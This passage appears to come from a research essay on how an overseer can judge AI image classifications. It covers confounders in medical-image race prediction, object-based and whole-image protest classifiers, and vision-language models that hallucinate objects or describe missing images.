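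How the image is taken also matters. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) says so in its title, and Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe view position as a major contributor. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race less accurately and did not carry over well to other institutions. The networks seemed to be predicting known confounders, which are other characteristics that differ between the groups.

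*RadDiff* (2026) describes a system that compares sets of X-rays in words. The paper concludes that confounders unrelated to biology largely drive race prediction. This conclusion goes further than the method allows, because finding a difference between two sets of images doesn't prove that a classifier relies on it.

The clearest local cue comes from microscope slides of skin. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) describes earlier work that traced part of the race signal to the epidermis, the outer layer of skin, where pigmentation is a plausible cause.

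A critic could therefore reply that "no local cue" only means "no cue found yet". For skin slides, the critic would have been at least partly right. The gist of abnormality may also become easier to explain, since *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* links that impression to measurements a computer can make across the whole mammogram. But some of the cues found so far, such as the percentages of grey, are properties of the whole image, so a model couldn't draw a useful box around them. Even where a local cue exists, an overseer may have to decide before anyone has found it.

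### What happens if the overseer insists on a list?

An overseer who accepts only judgements with listed cues would reject a radiologist's correct impression of the opposite breast. The radiologist might also meet the demand with a cue that had nothing to do with the impression. The clicking task shows how easily this can happen. Radiologists had to mark the most likely place for an abnormality even when they thought there was none, and in their best condition about four in five marks missed the cancer. Similarly, an explanation of a network that predicts race might cite bone density, which sounds plausible, but networks did about as well without it.

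Despite these cases, a model should still give reasons for some scene-level claims. Operating rooms are full of recognisable equipment, so there is reason to doubt a model that labels a photograph "operating room" but can't identify any of that equipment. Requiring a list of objects does the most harm when experts who can see the whole image can't name the evidence either.

### Track record in place of cues

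The alternative is to rely on a track record, meaning the measured accuracy of a person or model on cases where someone has established the truth independently, for example by biopsy. The overseer doesn't need to know how the person or model reaches a judgement, and can treat the judgement as the evidence, using its hit rate and false-alarm rate in Bayes' rule instead of the likelihoods of cue objects.

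A radiologist with a d′ of 1.16 and no bias towards either answer has a hit rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 28%. A verdict of "abnormal" therefore multiplies the odds of cancer by about 2.6. If half of the images show cancer, the probability after that verdict is 72%. But Evans and colleagues give the rate of cancer in North American screening as about 0.3%, and at that rate the same verdict raises the probability only to about 0.8%.

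A real track record can still provide too little support. Evans and colleagues call the signal "nowhere near definitive", and Raat and colleagues cite a d′ of 1.9 for radiologists who can examine mammograms freely. A weak impression may still be useful alongside other evidence. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* argues that first impressions add to what people or machines find when they inspect an image in detail.

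A group's record may also be a poor guide to one member's reliability. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images on two occasions, seeing each for half a second. Only 13 were consistent enough across the two occasions to meet the minimum standard for reliability. Agreement between radiologists was poor, at 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An overseer would need the particular radiologist's record, with enough cases to average out the inconsistency.

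Accuracy can also change with the population. The chest X-ray networks of Gichoya and colleagues kept an AUC above 0.91 on other hospitals' images, but their CT network fell from 0.92 to 0.80 on single slices from another dataset. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, the researcher Haoran Zhang advises users to train models on their own data when they have enough. A track record is likewise most informative when the test cases resemble the ones the overseer has to judge.

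Confounders are a more serious problem, because they can give a model an excellent record for the wrong reason. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that seemed to detect pneumonia or COVID-19 but had learned which hospital an image came from. Such a model would keep scoring well on new images from the same hospitals. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* reports that, among 112,104 chest X-rays, those taken from front to back were more likely to show common abnormalities than those taken from back to front. A model could therefore do better than chance by recognising the direction alone. To expose this, the overseer needs test cases where the confounder does not predict the diagnosis, such as healthy and sick patients X-rayed in the same direction.

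An overall score can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a network used race to misclassify Black patients, radiologists looking at the same images would not be able to tell. Gichoya and colleagues recommend auditing accuracy separately by race, sex and age. Such an audit could reveal unequal errors even if nobody identified the cue. It is also a better guide to harm than testing whether a network can predict race. Sutariya and Petersen point out that a network that can infer race doesn't necessarily use it to make a diagnosis.

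## Can visible objects show that a gathering is a protest?

In photographs of protests, unlike in mammograms, a viewer can easily name the cues, such as banners, flags, a crowd and a line of police, but all of them may also be present at a gathering that isn't a protest. Parades have flags and police, football supporters fill the streets and light flares, mourners at a vigil hold candles and portraits, and a film crew can stage any of these scenes.

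"This is a protest" is a claim about what people are doing and why, whereas "this is a kitchen" is a claim about a place and what it is for. A kitchen has a stove and sink because people cook and wash up there, and it is still a kitchen when nobody is in it. But the people at a protest could stand in the same square with the same flags because their team had won a cup.

The most detailed test of whether objects can support such a claim comes from political science. In *Improving Computer Vision Interpretability*, Scholz, Weidmann and colleagues (2024) trained programs to find protests among 141,538 images from Twitter. They define a protest as a publicly visible event that has at least one participant there in person and makes a political statement, meaning an objection to or criticism of a political actor or institution. One person with a placard can therefore count as a protest, but a placard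 tied to a fence cannot. A photograph can show that an event is public and that people are present, but a viewer usually has to infer the criticism unless a banner spells it out.

### What a place is for and what people do there

Objects are good evidence for "kitchen" partly because they show what people can do in the room. Greene and co-authors argued in 2016 that people categorise scenes mainly by function, meaning the actions someone could perform there. Anderson and colleagues report that in that study, the one of 311 narrow categories mentioned earlier, function also predicted people's categories better than did materials or the objects that tend to occur together.

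Function and objects are hard to separate in an experiment, though. For *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, researchers wanted scene categories in which function, objects and the features computed by a neural network varied independently. They generated many sets of categories, rejected the first 10,000, and took the next set with lower correlations than any before it. The lowest correlation in that set of 30 categories was still 0.23.

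A place's function is less helpful for identifying a protest. People can walk, gather and listen to speeches in a city square during a protest, a parade or a market, so knowing that the square allows these activities doesn't show which event is taking place. An overseer needs evidence of what the people there are doing.

People can recognise some activities at a glance. In *Actions at a glance*, Reger, Vrabie and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people 70 photographs of everyday actions for between 33 and 500 milliseconds, followed each with a mask, and asked them to type everything they had seen. Ten other people then checked all 2,100 descriptions against the photographs. After adjusting for how hard each photograph was, the researchers estimated that a photograph had to be visible for 61 milliseconds for half of the descriptions of actions to be correct, compared with 68 milliseconds for objects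 and 84 for scenes.

These scores included credit for vague answers such as "sitting" or "inside". Viewers needed to see a photograph for about 100 milliseconds to identify the specific action, such as making pottery rather than working at something, and for 112 milliseconds to identify the specific scene. These display times don't show which the brain recognises first. The researchers also chose every photograph for its action, which may have given actions an advantage.

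Objects seem to be more closely tied to actions than places are. At every exposure, viewers tended to describe actions better in the photographs whose objects they described better. Scene recognition had no such relationship with action recognition. This mildly supports the use of object lists, because a placard in someone's hand may help a viewer see what that person is doing. But the experiment didn't test crowds or protests. Someone might recognise marching or shouting in a tenth of a second without knowing whether the marchers oppose the government or support a football club.

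### A verdict from the objects alone

Early classifiers for protest images used the whole picture. Won, Steinert-Threlkeld and Joo (2017), in *Protest Activity Detection and Perceived Violence Estimation from Social Media Images*, collected 40,764 images, of which 11,659 showed protests. For many of the others, they chose difficult cases such as stadium crowds and flash mobs. Their network reached an AUC of 0.969, where guessing would give 0.5. It could also detect some visible attributes, but it didn't have to rely on them to classify an image as a protest or not.

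Scholz and colleagues wanted a classifier whose reasons researchers could read, so they made it decide from named objects only, in two stages.

1. A segmentation program outlines the objects in an image and gives each one a name from a fixed vocabulary.
2. A second program receives a row of numbers, one for each name in the vocabulary, and decides whether the image shows a protest.

The researchers tried four measures: whether an object was present, how many there were, the area of the largest one and the total area of all of them. For a picture of a candlelight vigil, the counts included 19 people, five posters, four candles, one flag and no guns. The second program never receives the image. Like an overseer, it has only a list to work from, though this list is unusually long and also records what the first program did not find.

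The images came from ten countries during periods that included large protests. Four coders shared the labelling and recorded how certain they were.

| Coders' verdict | Images |
|---|---|
| Protest, high certainty | 11,617 |
| Protest, low certainty | 3,950 |
| No protest, low certainty | 2,220 |
| No protest, high certainty | 123,751 |

The coders were unsure about a quarter of the images they labelled as protests, but about fewer than 2% of the others. Scholz and colleagues had them grade their certainty because a single image often lacks the context of the larger protest needed to interpret it. Two coders judged 65,120 of the images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.81 on whether an image showed a protest and 0.68 on the four certainty grades.

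Only 11% of the images showed protests, so a program that never labelled an image "protest" would be right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the program's "protest" labels that the coders agreed with. Recall is the share of the coders' protest images that the program also labelled "protest".

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

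A program that makes no mistakes has an F1 of 1, and a low value for either measure lowers F1. The table gives results for images the programs had not trained on. The vision transformer is a newer type of image network than the ResNet50.

| What the program received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Objects, from a vocabulary of 80 names | rarely above 0.5 |
| Objects, from a vocabulary of 1,203 names | 0.72 at best |
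| Whole image (ResNet50) | 0.75 |
| Whole image (vision transformer) | 0.82 |

The preprint of July 2024 and the version that the journal *Political Analysis* published that December give the same figures.

Using more object names helped a great deal, while the choice between recording presence, counts or areas usually mattered much less. With 1,203 names, the object-based program almost matched the ResNet50, which used the whole image. The vision transformer, which also used the whole image, was clearly better than both. The test set had 3,113 protest images, and the reported precision and recall imply that the object-based program found about 2,080 of them and the transformer about 2,510. The object-based program also wrongly labelled about 580 other images as protests, compared with about 480 for the transformer. Using the whole image therefore helped mainly in finding protests that the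 object list failed to reveal.

### Why did the whole image do better?

Scholz and colleagues suggest two explanations. The vocabulary lacks terms for some objects that matter for protests, such as "police officer" and "fire", and extracting the objects discards their context. Mistakes by the segmentation program probably contribute too, because the second program can't use a poster that the first one misses or misnames.

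The researchers sorted the images into 30 groups of similar pictures to see where the errors fell, and named each group based on sample images. The best object-based program had these results on eight of the groups.

| Group of images | Protests found | Other images labelled "protest" |
|---|---|---|
| Protests with flags | 714 of 772 | 38 of 52 |
| Protests with signboards | 450 of 624 | 32 of 152 |
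| Large mass protests | 365 of 532 | 77 of 185 |
| Gatherings | 210 of 347 | 118 of 532 |
| Police | 59 of 133 | 34 of 322 |
| Fire and smoke | 64 of 165 | 25 of 267 |
| Concerts | 1 of 8 | 10 of 460 |
| Football matches | 0 of 1 | 7 of 413 |

The program missed more than half of the protests in the police group and the fire group, as one would expect if it had no names for the things in them that best indicate a protest. Won and colleagues' network could already detect such things in 2017, with an AUC of 0.98 for fire or smoke and 0.92 for police or troops. With a larger vocabulary, the program would probably identify many of the protests it missed.

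Missing names are a less convincing explanation for the errors with flags and crowds, because the vocabulary has words for flags, banners and people. The program's F1 for the flag group was 0.94, its highest, but nearly all the images in that group were protests. A program that answered "protest" every time would have scored 0.97. Of the 52 images that weren't protests, the object-based program got 38 wrong. These 52 were probably harder than most, because the sorting used features from the vision transformer, which placed them among the protests they resembled. They are also the most important alternatives to rule out when flags and a crowd are the evidence for a protest.

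Pictures of football matches and concerts caused few false alarms, but this doesn't show that the program could recognise a football celebration. Pictures of a match are likely to contain a pitch and players, while pictures of supporters waving flags in a street would probably fall into one of the other groups.

Ambiguous images don't explain the gap either. When the researchers repeated the test with only the images that coders had labelled with high certainty, F1 rose to 0.76 for objects and 0.88 for the vision transformer, and the gap grew slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. So reducing an image to its objects loses useful information even when coders are confident in the label.

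### Which objects counted as evidence?

To find out which objects the program depended on, Scholz and colleagues shuffled the values for one kind of object among the images and measured how far F1 fell. Shuffling the area covered by people lowered it by 0.19. The drop was only 0.03 for flags, 0.02 for signboards and 0.01 for banners.

People covered 34% of the average protest image and 22% of the average image of anything else. Their presence helps distinguish a protest from a plate of food or a landscape, which is a large part of the task when most of the images are ordinary tweets, but it does little to distinguish a protest from a parade. Having the largest effect in this test doesn't make "people" strong evidence for an overseer who already knows that the photograph shows a crowd.

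The small drops for flags and signboards may understate their value. If protesters tend to carry flags, banners and signboards together, the program can still rely on the others when one is shuffled. The researchers also ran the test on the training images, where the program's F1 was 1, so the drops could differ for new images. Posters covered less of the protest images than of the other images, perhaps because a close-up of a poster isn't enough to show a protest.

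A human coder chose similar objects. She looked at 1,000 of the protest images, 100 from each country, and named up to three objects in each that were most important for recognising it as a protest. Her 2,210 answers included people (776), flags (430), posters (216), signboards (195), banners (118), masks (97), police (84) and fire (43). Scholz and colleagues conclude that people and the program largely use the same objects.

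The exercise can't support that much. Its only coder already knew that every image showed a protest, and she could answer only with objects, so she couldn't say that the crowd was blocking a road or that the police were facing it. The exercise is more useful as a check on the first stage. The segmentation program's labels matched hers for 68% of her objects, or 74% when "person" counted as a match for "child". The program repeatedly misidentified objects that she took to be weapons.

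The two collections also show how much the frequency of an object depends on which protests researchers include. Won and colleagues searched for images with general words such as "riot" and with the names of events such as Black Lives Matter and the Women's March. Of their protest images, 83% contained a sign, but only 8% contained a flag, 7% police or troops, and 6% fire or smoke. Flags were far more prominent in the later collection, where the coder named them 430 times in 1,000 images. An overseer who used the earlier figures would think flags were rare at protests.

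Classifiers that use the whole image have the same difficulty. Won and colleagues' network had an F1 of 0.51 on the later collection, compared with 0.75 for a network of the same design trained on that collection. Scholz and colleagues think the first network scored lower mainly because it was trained on a smaller and different set of images.

### The same object in different countries

Some objects were important in only a few countries. Cars mattered in Argentina, where many people protested from their vehicles in 2020 because quarantine rules required distancing. They also mattered in South Africa, but there rioters looted and burned cars and trucks in July 2021. Candles stood out in Lebanon in 2019. Protesters lit them to mourn Alaa Abou Fakhr, whom security forces had shot, and women carried them on marches. In Russia, posters were unusually important during the 2019 protests for free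 elections in Moscow.

A single diagnosticity for "car" or "candle" would therefore mislead an overseer. Most photographs of cars don't show protests, and candles also appear at religious services and birthday parties. Whether a line of cars suggests a protest or a traffic jam depends on where and when someone took the photograph. Without that information, an overseer can't know which figure to use, even with a perfect list of objects.

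Performance also varied between countries. The best object-based program had an F1 of 0.82 for Algeria and 0.43 for Bahrain, and the vision transformer had 0.91 and 0.67. Protests made up 24% of the Algerian images but only 2% of those from Bahrain. False alarms lower F1 more when protests are rare, so Bahrain's lower scores don't necessarily mean that protests there are harder to recognise.

### Vision-language models and protest images

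A vision-language model can describe police officers, fire or people shouting because it isn't limited to 1,203 names. This removes one weakness of the two-stage method, but tests on protest images so far have mostly used small models.

*Zero-Shot Protest Event Detection with Images and Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared a small model called Unum with two sizes of LLaVA, an open model. The test used 26,142 protest images and a million random images from Twitter, and the models had no training for the task. The larger models wrote better captions and were better at rejecting images that didn't show protests, but they weren't significantly better at finding the ones that did. Classifying the images from the models' captions was more accurate than asking the models directly whether each image showed a protest. This is promising for an overseer who has only text, because a caption can describe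 actions and relationships as well as objects.

Prasse, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *From Codebooks to VLMs*, tested newer models on images from posts about climate change. One task was to label the climate action in each image as protest, politics, sustainable energy, fossil energy, something else or none. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did best overall. It correctly labelled 78% of the protest images, but annotators had chosen "protest" for only 56% of the images it gave that label, resulting in an F1 of 0.65.

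Protest isn't among the five most frequent confusions for this task. The model mostly confused the vaguer labels, for example by putting 32% of the "politics" images under "other climate action". But the ranking is based on the share of each true category that receives a wrong label, so a large category can produce many false alarms and still rank low. Judging by the published figures, the model wrongly labelled about 850 images as protests. More than 35,000 images showed no climate action, and mislabelling 2.4% of them as protests would account for all 850.

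The 0.65 isn't directly comparable with the 0.72 and 0.82 of the earlier study, because the two studies defined protest differently. Annotators for Prasse and colleagues counted text, symbols and artistic depictions, so a poster advertising a march could count as a protest. The coders for Scholz and colleagues would have rejected it because no protester was present. Also, other AI models generated the initial labels for Prasse and colleagues, and three annotators then checked them. All three accepted the label for only 64% of the images in the climate-action task.

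Explaining "climate action" in the prompt gave better and more consistent results on this task, while telling models to think step by step made most tasks harder for them. For an abstract claim like "protest", an overseer should also check how the model defines the term, because two models could identify the same objects in a picture of a march poster but disagree about whether it shows a protest.

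### Information that the list loses and information that the photograph lacks

The difference between F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.82 reflects information lost when a program reduces an image to a list of objects. It can't reflect information missing from the image, because the coders who supplied the correct answers also had only the image. If a photograph from a film set convinced them, it entered the collection as a protest, and a program that labeled it a protest was scored as correct. Even an F1 of 1 would mean only that the program agreed with the coders on every image, and some of the events could still have been something other than protests.

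A better list can recover much of what the objects' names leave out. It can include names that a fixed vocabulary lacks, such as "police officer", and the words on a banner, which may be the best evidence in the photograph. "Banner" fits a protest and a cup final equally well, but "banner demanding free elections" fits a protest better. The list can also describe actions, such as shouting or blocking a road, and whether the police are facing the crowd or walking at the head of it. Scholz and colleagues considered adding the distances between objects but point out that the number of combinations grows very quickly. With 1,203 names, there are more than 720,000 possible pairs. A vision-language model can avoid this problem by describing only the relationships that bear on the claim.

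A list of objects can't supply the date, the place, the caption or the participants' intentions if the photograph doesn't show them. Suppose a model lists candles, portraits and a silent crowd in a city square. If the photograph comes from Lebanon in late 2019, it may well show a protest. If it comes from another city on the anniversary of an earthquake, the same objects probably show a memorial. Adding the number of candles or the colour of the portraits wouldn't help, because those details are about as likely in either case. In the extreme case, a film crew has copied the banners, the police and the shouting and kept its cameras out of the frame, so listing more objects doesn't change the odds that the protest is real.

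The missing information has to come from outside the picture. Every image Scholz and colleagues collected came from a tweet with a known time and location, but they asked for judgements based on the picture alone. They note that other researchers have improved classification by combining images with the text of posts. An overseer could ask for the caption, the time and place of the photograph, and news reports of the event. The caption would need checking too, since someone can post an old photograph as if it were new.

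The model can also make a narrower claim, such as "People are holding signs that demand free elections, and police are facing them." This describes only what is visible, so a detailed list of grounded objects, words and positions could support all of it. "This is a protest" adds that the people are there to make those demands. An overseer might accept the first claim based on the list alone, but ask where the photograph came from before accepting the second.

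## Are the listed objects seen, or guessed from the scene?

A list of placards and police can support even the narrower claim only if the placards and police are in the photograph. A model that has classified a photograph as an operating room is also likely to output "surgical lamp", because nearly all operating rooms have one, and it may do so even when no lamp is visible. The overseer would then treat the lamp as support for "operating room", although the model had inferred the lamp from that label.

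### Why a guessed cue adds no evidence

Let V be the model's verdict that a photograph shows an operating room, and L its report of a surgical lamp. If the model reports a lamp whenever it reaches this verdict, whatever is in the photograph, then

P(L | V, operating room) = P(L | V, another scene)

P(operating room | V, L) = P(operating room | V)

The second line follows from the first by Bayes' rule, because a report that is equally probable in either case has a likelihood ratio of 1. The verdict may still deserve trust if the model has a good track record, but the reported lamp is no further evidence for it, and neither would be ten more objects guessed in the same way.

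If a model only sometimes guesses objects from the scene, its cues become weaker but not worthless, and the strongest cues lose the most. In the example's assumed figures, a human arm with a drip is visible in 50% of photographs of operating rooms and 1% of those of veterinary theatres, a ratio of 50. Suppose that a model, having decided that a photograph shows an operating room, reports every visible arm but also reports one in 10% of the photographs that have none. It would then report an arm in 55% of the operating rooms and 10.9% of the veterinary theatres, and the ratio would fall to 5. Most of the arms it reported in veterinary theatres would be guesses. With the same rate of guessing, the ratio for a weak cue such as the lamp, compared with a procedure room, would fall only from 1.9 to 1.7.

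### Early measures of invented objects

Researchers use the term "object hallucination" for mentioning objects that are absent from an image or inconsistent with it. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the example of models that added a bottle, a beverage and a condiment to a description, all objects often found on a dining table.

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the first well-known measure, CHAIR, in 2018, when image-captioning programs were much simpler. It compares a caption with the objects known to be in the image and calculates the share of mentioned objects that aren't there. If a model lists a lamp, a table and an anaesthesia machine, and there is no lamp, the share is one third. A model can score well by mentioning very little. POPE, the test the 2023 paper introduced, avoids this by asking yes-or-no questions about particular objects,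 such as whether there is a baseball bat in the image.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) names three main factors behind these errors: co-occurrence (the tendency of certain objects to appear together), the model's uncertainty, and the object's position in the generated text. Co-occurrence makes object lists informative, but it can also lead a model that has detected a stove to add a sink that isn't there. Objects with a high object frequency should be most at risk, because a model could guess them correctly most of the time.

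### Expected objects that are absent

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, tested what happens when an object and its scene don't match. They wrote 2,000 yes-or-no questions about 1,000 photographs. Half were about objects that were present but unexpected, and half about objects that were expected but absent. GPT-5 missed a prominent train in a photograph of an office, and in a photograph of a baseball field it reported a ball that wasn't there.

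To find unexpected objects, the researchers gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a photograph and asked whether one of the smaller objects was likely to be there. They kept the objects for which it answered no. To find expected objects, they looked for the most similar other photograph. They then ranked absent objects by how well they matched that second photograph, using CLIP, a program that scores how well a text matches an image. In one example, the top three were an oven, a microwave and a spoon.

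Repeating the test with objects chosen at random shows how much the scene contributed to the errors. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. Grounding DINO is an object detector that draws boxes around objects the user names.

| Model | Random absent object reported | Expected absent object reported | Random present object missed | Unexpected present object missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
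| GPT-5 | 3.9% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.9% | 16.1% | 17.1% | 25.7% |
| InternVL3-9B | 2.2% | 18.3% | 19.1% | 31.2% |
| Emu3 | 2.7% | 18.8% | 32.8% | 51.3% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 14.5% | 47.0% | 4.5% | 8.4% |

The four vision-language models reported absent objects roughly four to eight times as often when the scene made those objects plausible. Missed objects are just as worrying for an overseer, because a model is most likely to leave out objects that don't fit the scene. A dog on the operating table, for example, would be strong evidence against "operating room". Both kinds of error make the list fit the claim better than the photograph does.

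These rates don't apply directly to lists of cue objects. Li and colleagues chose difficult questions, and each question named the object, whereas a model writing a list has to choose which objects to name. Their photographs also had more small objects than POPE's, which makes the test harder for a reason unrelated to context. But size doesn't explain the whole difference, because GPT-5 missed 15.7% of the large objects in this test and 5.7% of those in POPE.

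The researchers also sorted errors that persisted however they worded the question. For each of three models, they attributed 23 to 25 errors to expectations about the whole scene, 14 to 19 to objects that tend to occur together, and 8 to 11 to a set with one piece missing. They conclude that models have the most difficulty with the meaning of the whole scene. But about half of the 300 questions they checked by hand depended on the whole scene, so about half of the errors should be of that kind even if all three kinds were equally difficult.

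A model can rely on the scene to name an object even when the object is present. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) describes photographs into which researchers inserted objects that suited the scene to varying degrees. How well an object suited its scene affected how models referred to it. A model might therefore draw an accurate box around a lamp but call it "surgical" only because it has taken the room for an operating room. That label would depend on the model's conclusion about the room, so it would not be independent evidence for that conclusion.

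### Missing parts

Expectations are even stronger for the parts of a familiar object. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited 118 photographs to remove an essential part, such as an aeroplane's engines. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models correctly reported the part as visible in 93% to 98% of the original photographs, but correctly reported it as not visible in only 44% to 75% of the edited ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst.

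The lowest score exaggerates the problem somewhat, because an overseer could discount an object that the model describes as hard to see. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "hard to see" for 40% of the edited photographs and "clearly visible" for only 16%. Qwen 3.5 Flash answered "clearly visible" for 52%, and an overseer would have no reason to doubt those answers.

Guo and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the models that a detector had not found the part helped some of them, but only one result exceeded 80%. The message also gave the detector's confidence as low, so a model could reasonably have treated the result as unreliable. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2. When three models could crop and enlarge the image or change its contrast, their scores rose by at most five percentage points, so a closer look apparently helps little when the model still has the whole image.

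The study's 118 photographs are enough to show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Guo and colleagues also argue that missing parts are harder for models than missing objects, because a bathroom without a toothbrush is much more plausible than an aeroplane without engines. An operating room without a surgical lamp is probably between the two in plausibility.

### Descriptions of images that don't exist

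In the extreme case, a model describes a picture without having received one. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines a mirage as an answer that describes a non-existent image without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the image is missing. The paper distinguishes this from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real input. A mirage can be correct, because the model may guess the answer and then describe an image that would justify it.

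Researchers wrote 200 questions that assume an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models with no image attached. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions common in such tests, the rate for most models was 90% to 100%. The descriptions included specific licence plates and expiry dates.

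Such questions reveal a lot about the expected image. A model that has to name a scene without a hint from the user has less information, so its rate might be lower. But an overseer who asks "Which objects show that this is an operating room?" names the scene, and a model could write a convincing list from the question alone.

When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that didn't exist, it described diseases more often than normal results. Its common diagnoses included melanoma and a severe type of heart attack. The model's guesses may reflect what people photograph and ask about more than what is common in the world. If so, a guessed list for "protest" might include fire or riot police more often than they appear at real protests.

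Asadi and colleagues then calculated how much of a model's accuracy on six standard tests survived without the images:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The average was 70% to 80%. This shows that many of the test questions can be answered from their text, but it doesn't show that the models ignore images when they have them. A model might use the image for a question it could have answered without it, and the researchers say they don't claim that models never use images.

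Asadi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 questions without their images. It was less accurate on most types of question when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt only asked the question. This difference is harder to explain, but they suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the tests when it answers as if an image were present. Asking a model to guess may therefore lead researchers to underestimate how much it can produce without an image.

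An overseer can't recognise a mirage by reading it. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions that models wrote with images and those they wrote without them. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes the same point about the harder case in which the model has an image but doesn't use it. It therefore compares each answer with the one the model gave to the same question without the image.

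### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way models learn. Standard training rewards a model for giving the right answer to a question about an image. A model that ignored the image would lose only the information that the image adds once the question is known, which is very little when the answer is predictable from the question. Training also seldom includes missing or mismatched images, so nothing teaches the model what to do with them. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap with the images that its training makes likely:

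p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q)

The sum runs over possible images v, and p̂(v | q) is the probability of each image given the question q. The answer a is therefore about the expected image. The equation is an assumption about how models behave, not a measurement, but it describes the same circular reasoning as the example of the invented lamp.

Their remedy has two stages. The first trains the part of the model that converts image features for the language model, so that the correct image for a question matches it better than incorrect images do. The second shows the model each question with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The model learns to answer when it has the correct image and decline otherwise.

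The researchers trained ten open models this way, some of them several times with different random starting points. The share of blank or wrong images that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. These figures come from an AI judge that flagged more mirages than human annotators did, so the true rates are probably lower before and after training.

The averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they trained four times, show where the errors remained.

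| Input | Error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image of a different kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Declined to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The drawback is that the model declines more questions it should answer. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 25% across the four runs, and one version of another model declined 44% of the questions about correct images.

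The examples of wrong images were essential. Training on correct images alone raised the mirage rate to 96%, and teaching the model to decline unanswerable questions about correct images left it at 77%.

The training helped least with wrong images of the same kind. These are the closest to the overseer's problem, because a veterinary theatre resembles an operating room far more than a blank image does. The study also doesn't test whether a model would still list a lamp when shown a real photograph of an operating room without one. On a separate test of hallucination with real images, the trained model did no better than the original.

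### The newest models

Current models make few errors on simple visual questions, but their remaining errors are largely visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into families of four close variants. On average, the same five models answered every variant correctly on all four tries in 86% of families.

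Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text. Several companies' models failed a question about how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. This kind of mistake could come from assuming that every mug has steam or from counting badly, and the published results don't separate the two. The researchers also deliberately included questions that some model had already failed, so the error rates would be lower for ordinary photographs.

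In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models from different companies all failed 461 of the 2,876 questions on all three attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later, came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested, but did worse than Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colour. An overseer therefore can't assume the best model overall is the best at checking every kind of cue.

Neither test measures how often a model invents an object that suits the scene. The results of Li and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues address this more directly, but for older models. The newest models probably invent fewer objects, though a rate far below GPT-5's 15.6% could still weaken a strong cue considerably. In the stipulated example, if a model invented an arm in only 2% of the photographs without one, the arm's ratio would fall from 50 to 17.

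### People also use the scene to recognise objects

Davenport and Potter reported in 2004 that people recognise objects more accurately in scenes that suit them, and Brady and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with priests and football fields. Psychologists have disagreed about whether the scene changes how the object looks or only helps the viewer guess. Someone who glimpses a church and a dark upright shape might answer "priest" without having seen one. Guessing from the scene like this would give the right answer for a priest in a church but the wrong one for a priest on a football field. Accuracy at naming objects therefore can't show which explanation is right.

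More recent evidence suggests that a scene helps people recognise objects at least partly by changing what they see. *Objects sharpen visual scene representations* (Brandman and Peelen, 2023) reviews studies in which blurry objects looked sharper to people when the surrounding scene was visible. In brain scans, showing a blurred object in its original scene made the response to it more like the response to a clear picture of the object. Disrupting an object-processing area of the brain about 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared made people worse at recognising objects with the help of a scene, but not at recognising objects shown alone.

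Objects also influence how people see scenes. Brandman and Peelen recorded the brain activity of 28 people as they looked at blurred scenes, with or without a clear object. They trained a program to classify scenes as indoor or outdoor from the brain activity that intact scenes produced, then applied it to the activity from the blurred ones. About 320 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the program was more accurate when the blurred scene contained an object. It couldn't distinguish indoor from outdoor when people saw the object alone, so the object seems to have clarified the scene itself.

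The overseer has the same problem whether the scene helps a viewer see an object more clearly or prompts a guess. If a viewer could identify a lamp only because of the room around it, using the lamp as evidence about the room partly counts the same evidence twice. But training people or models to ignore context would be a mistake. Most objects appear where one would expect them, so context usually leads to the right name, especially for objects that are hard to make out.

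### How far does a box help?

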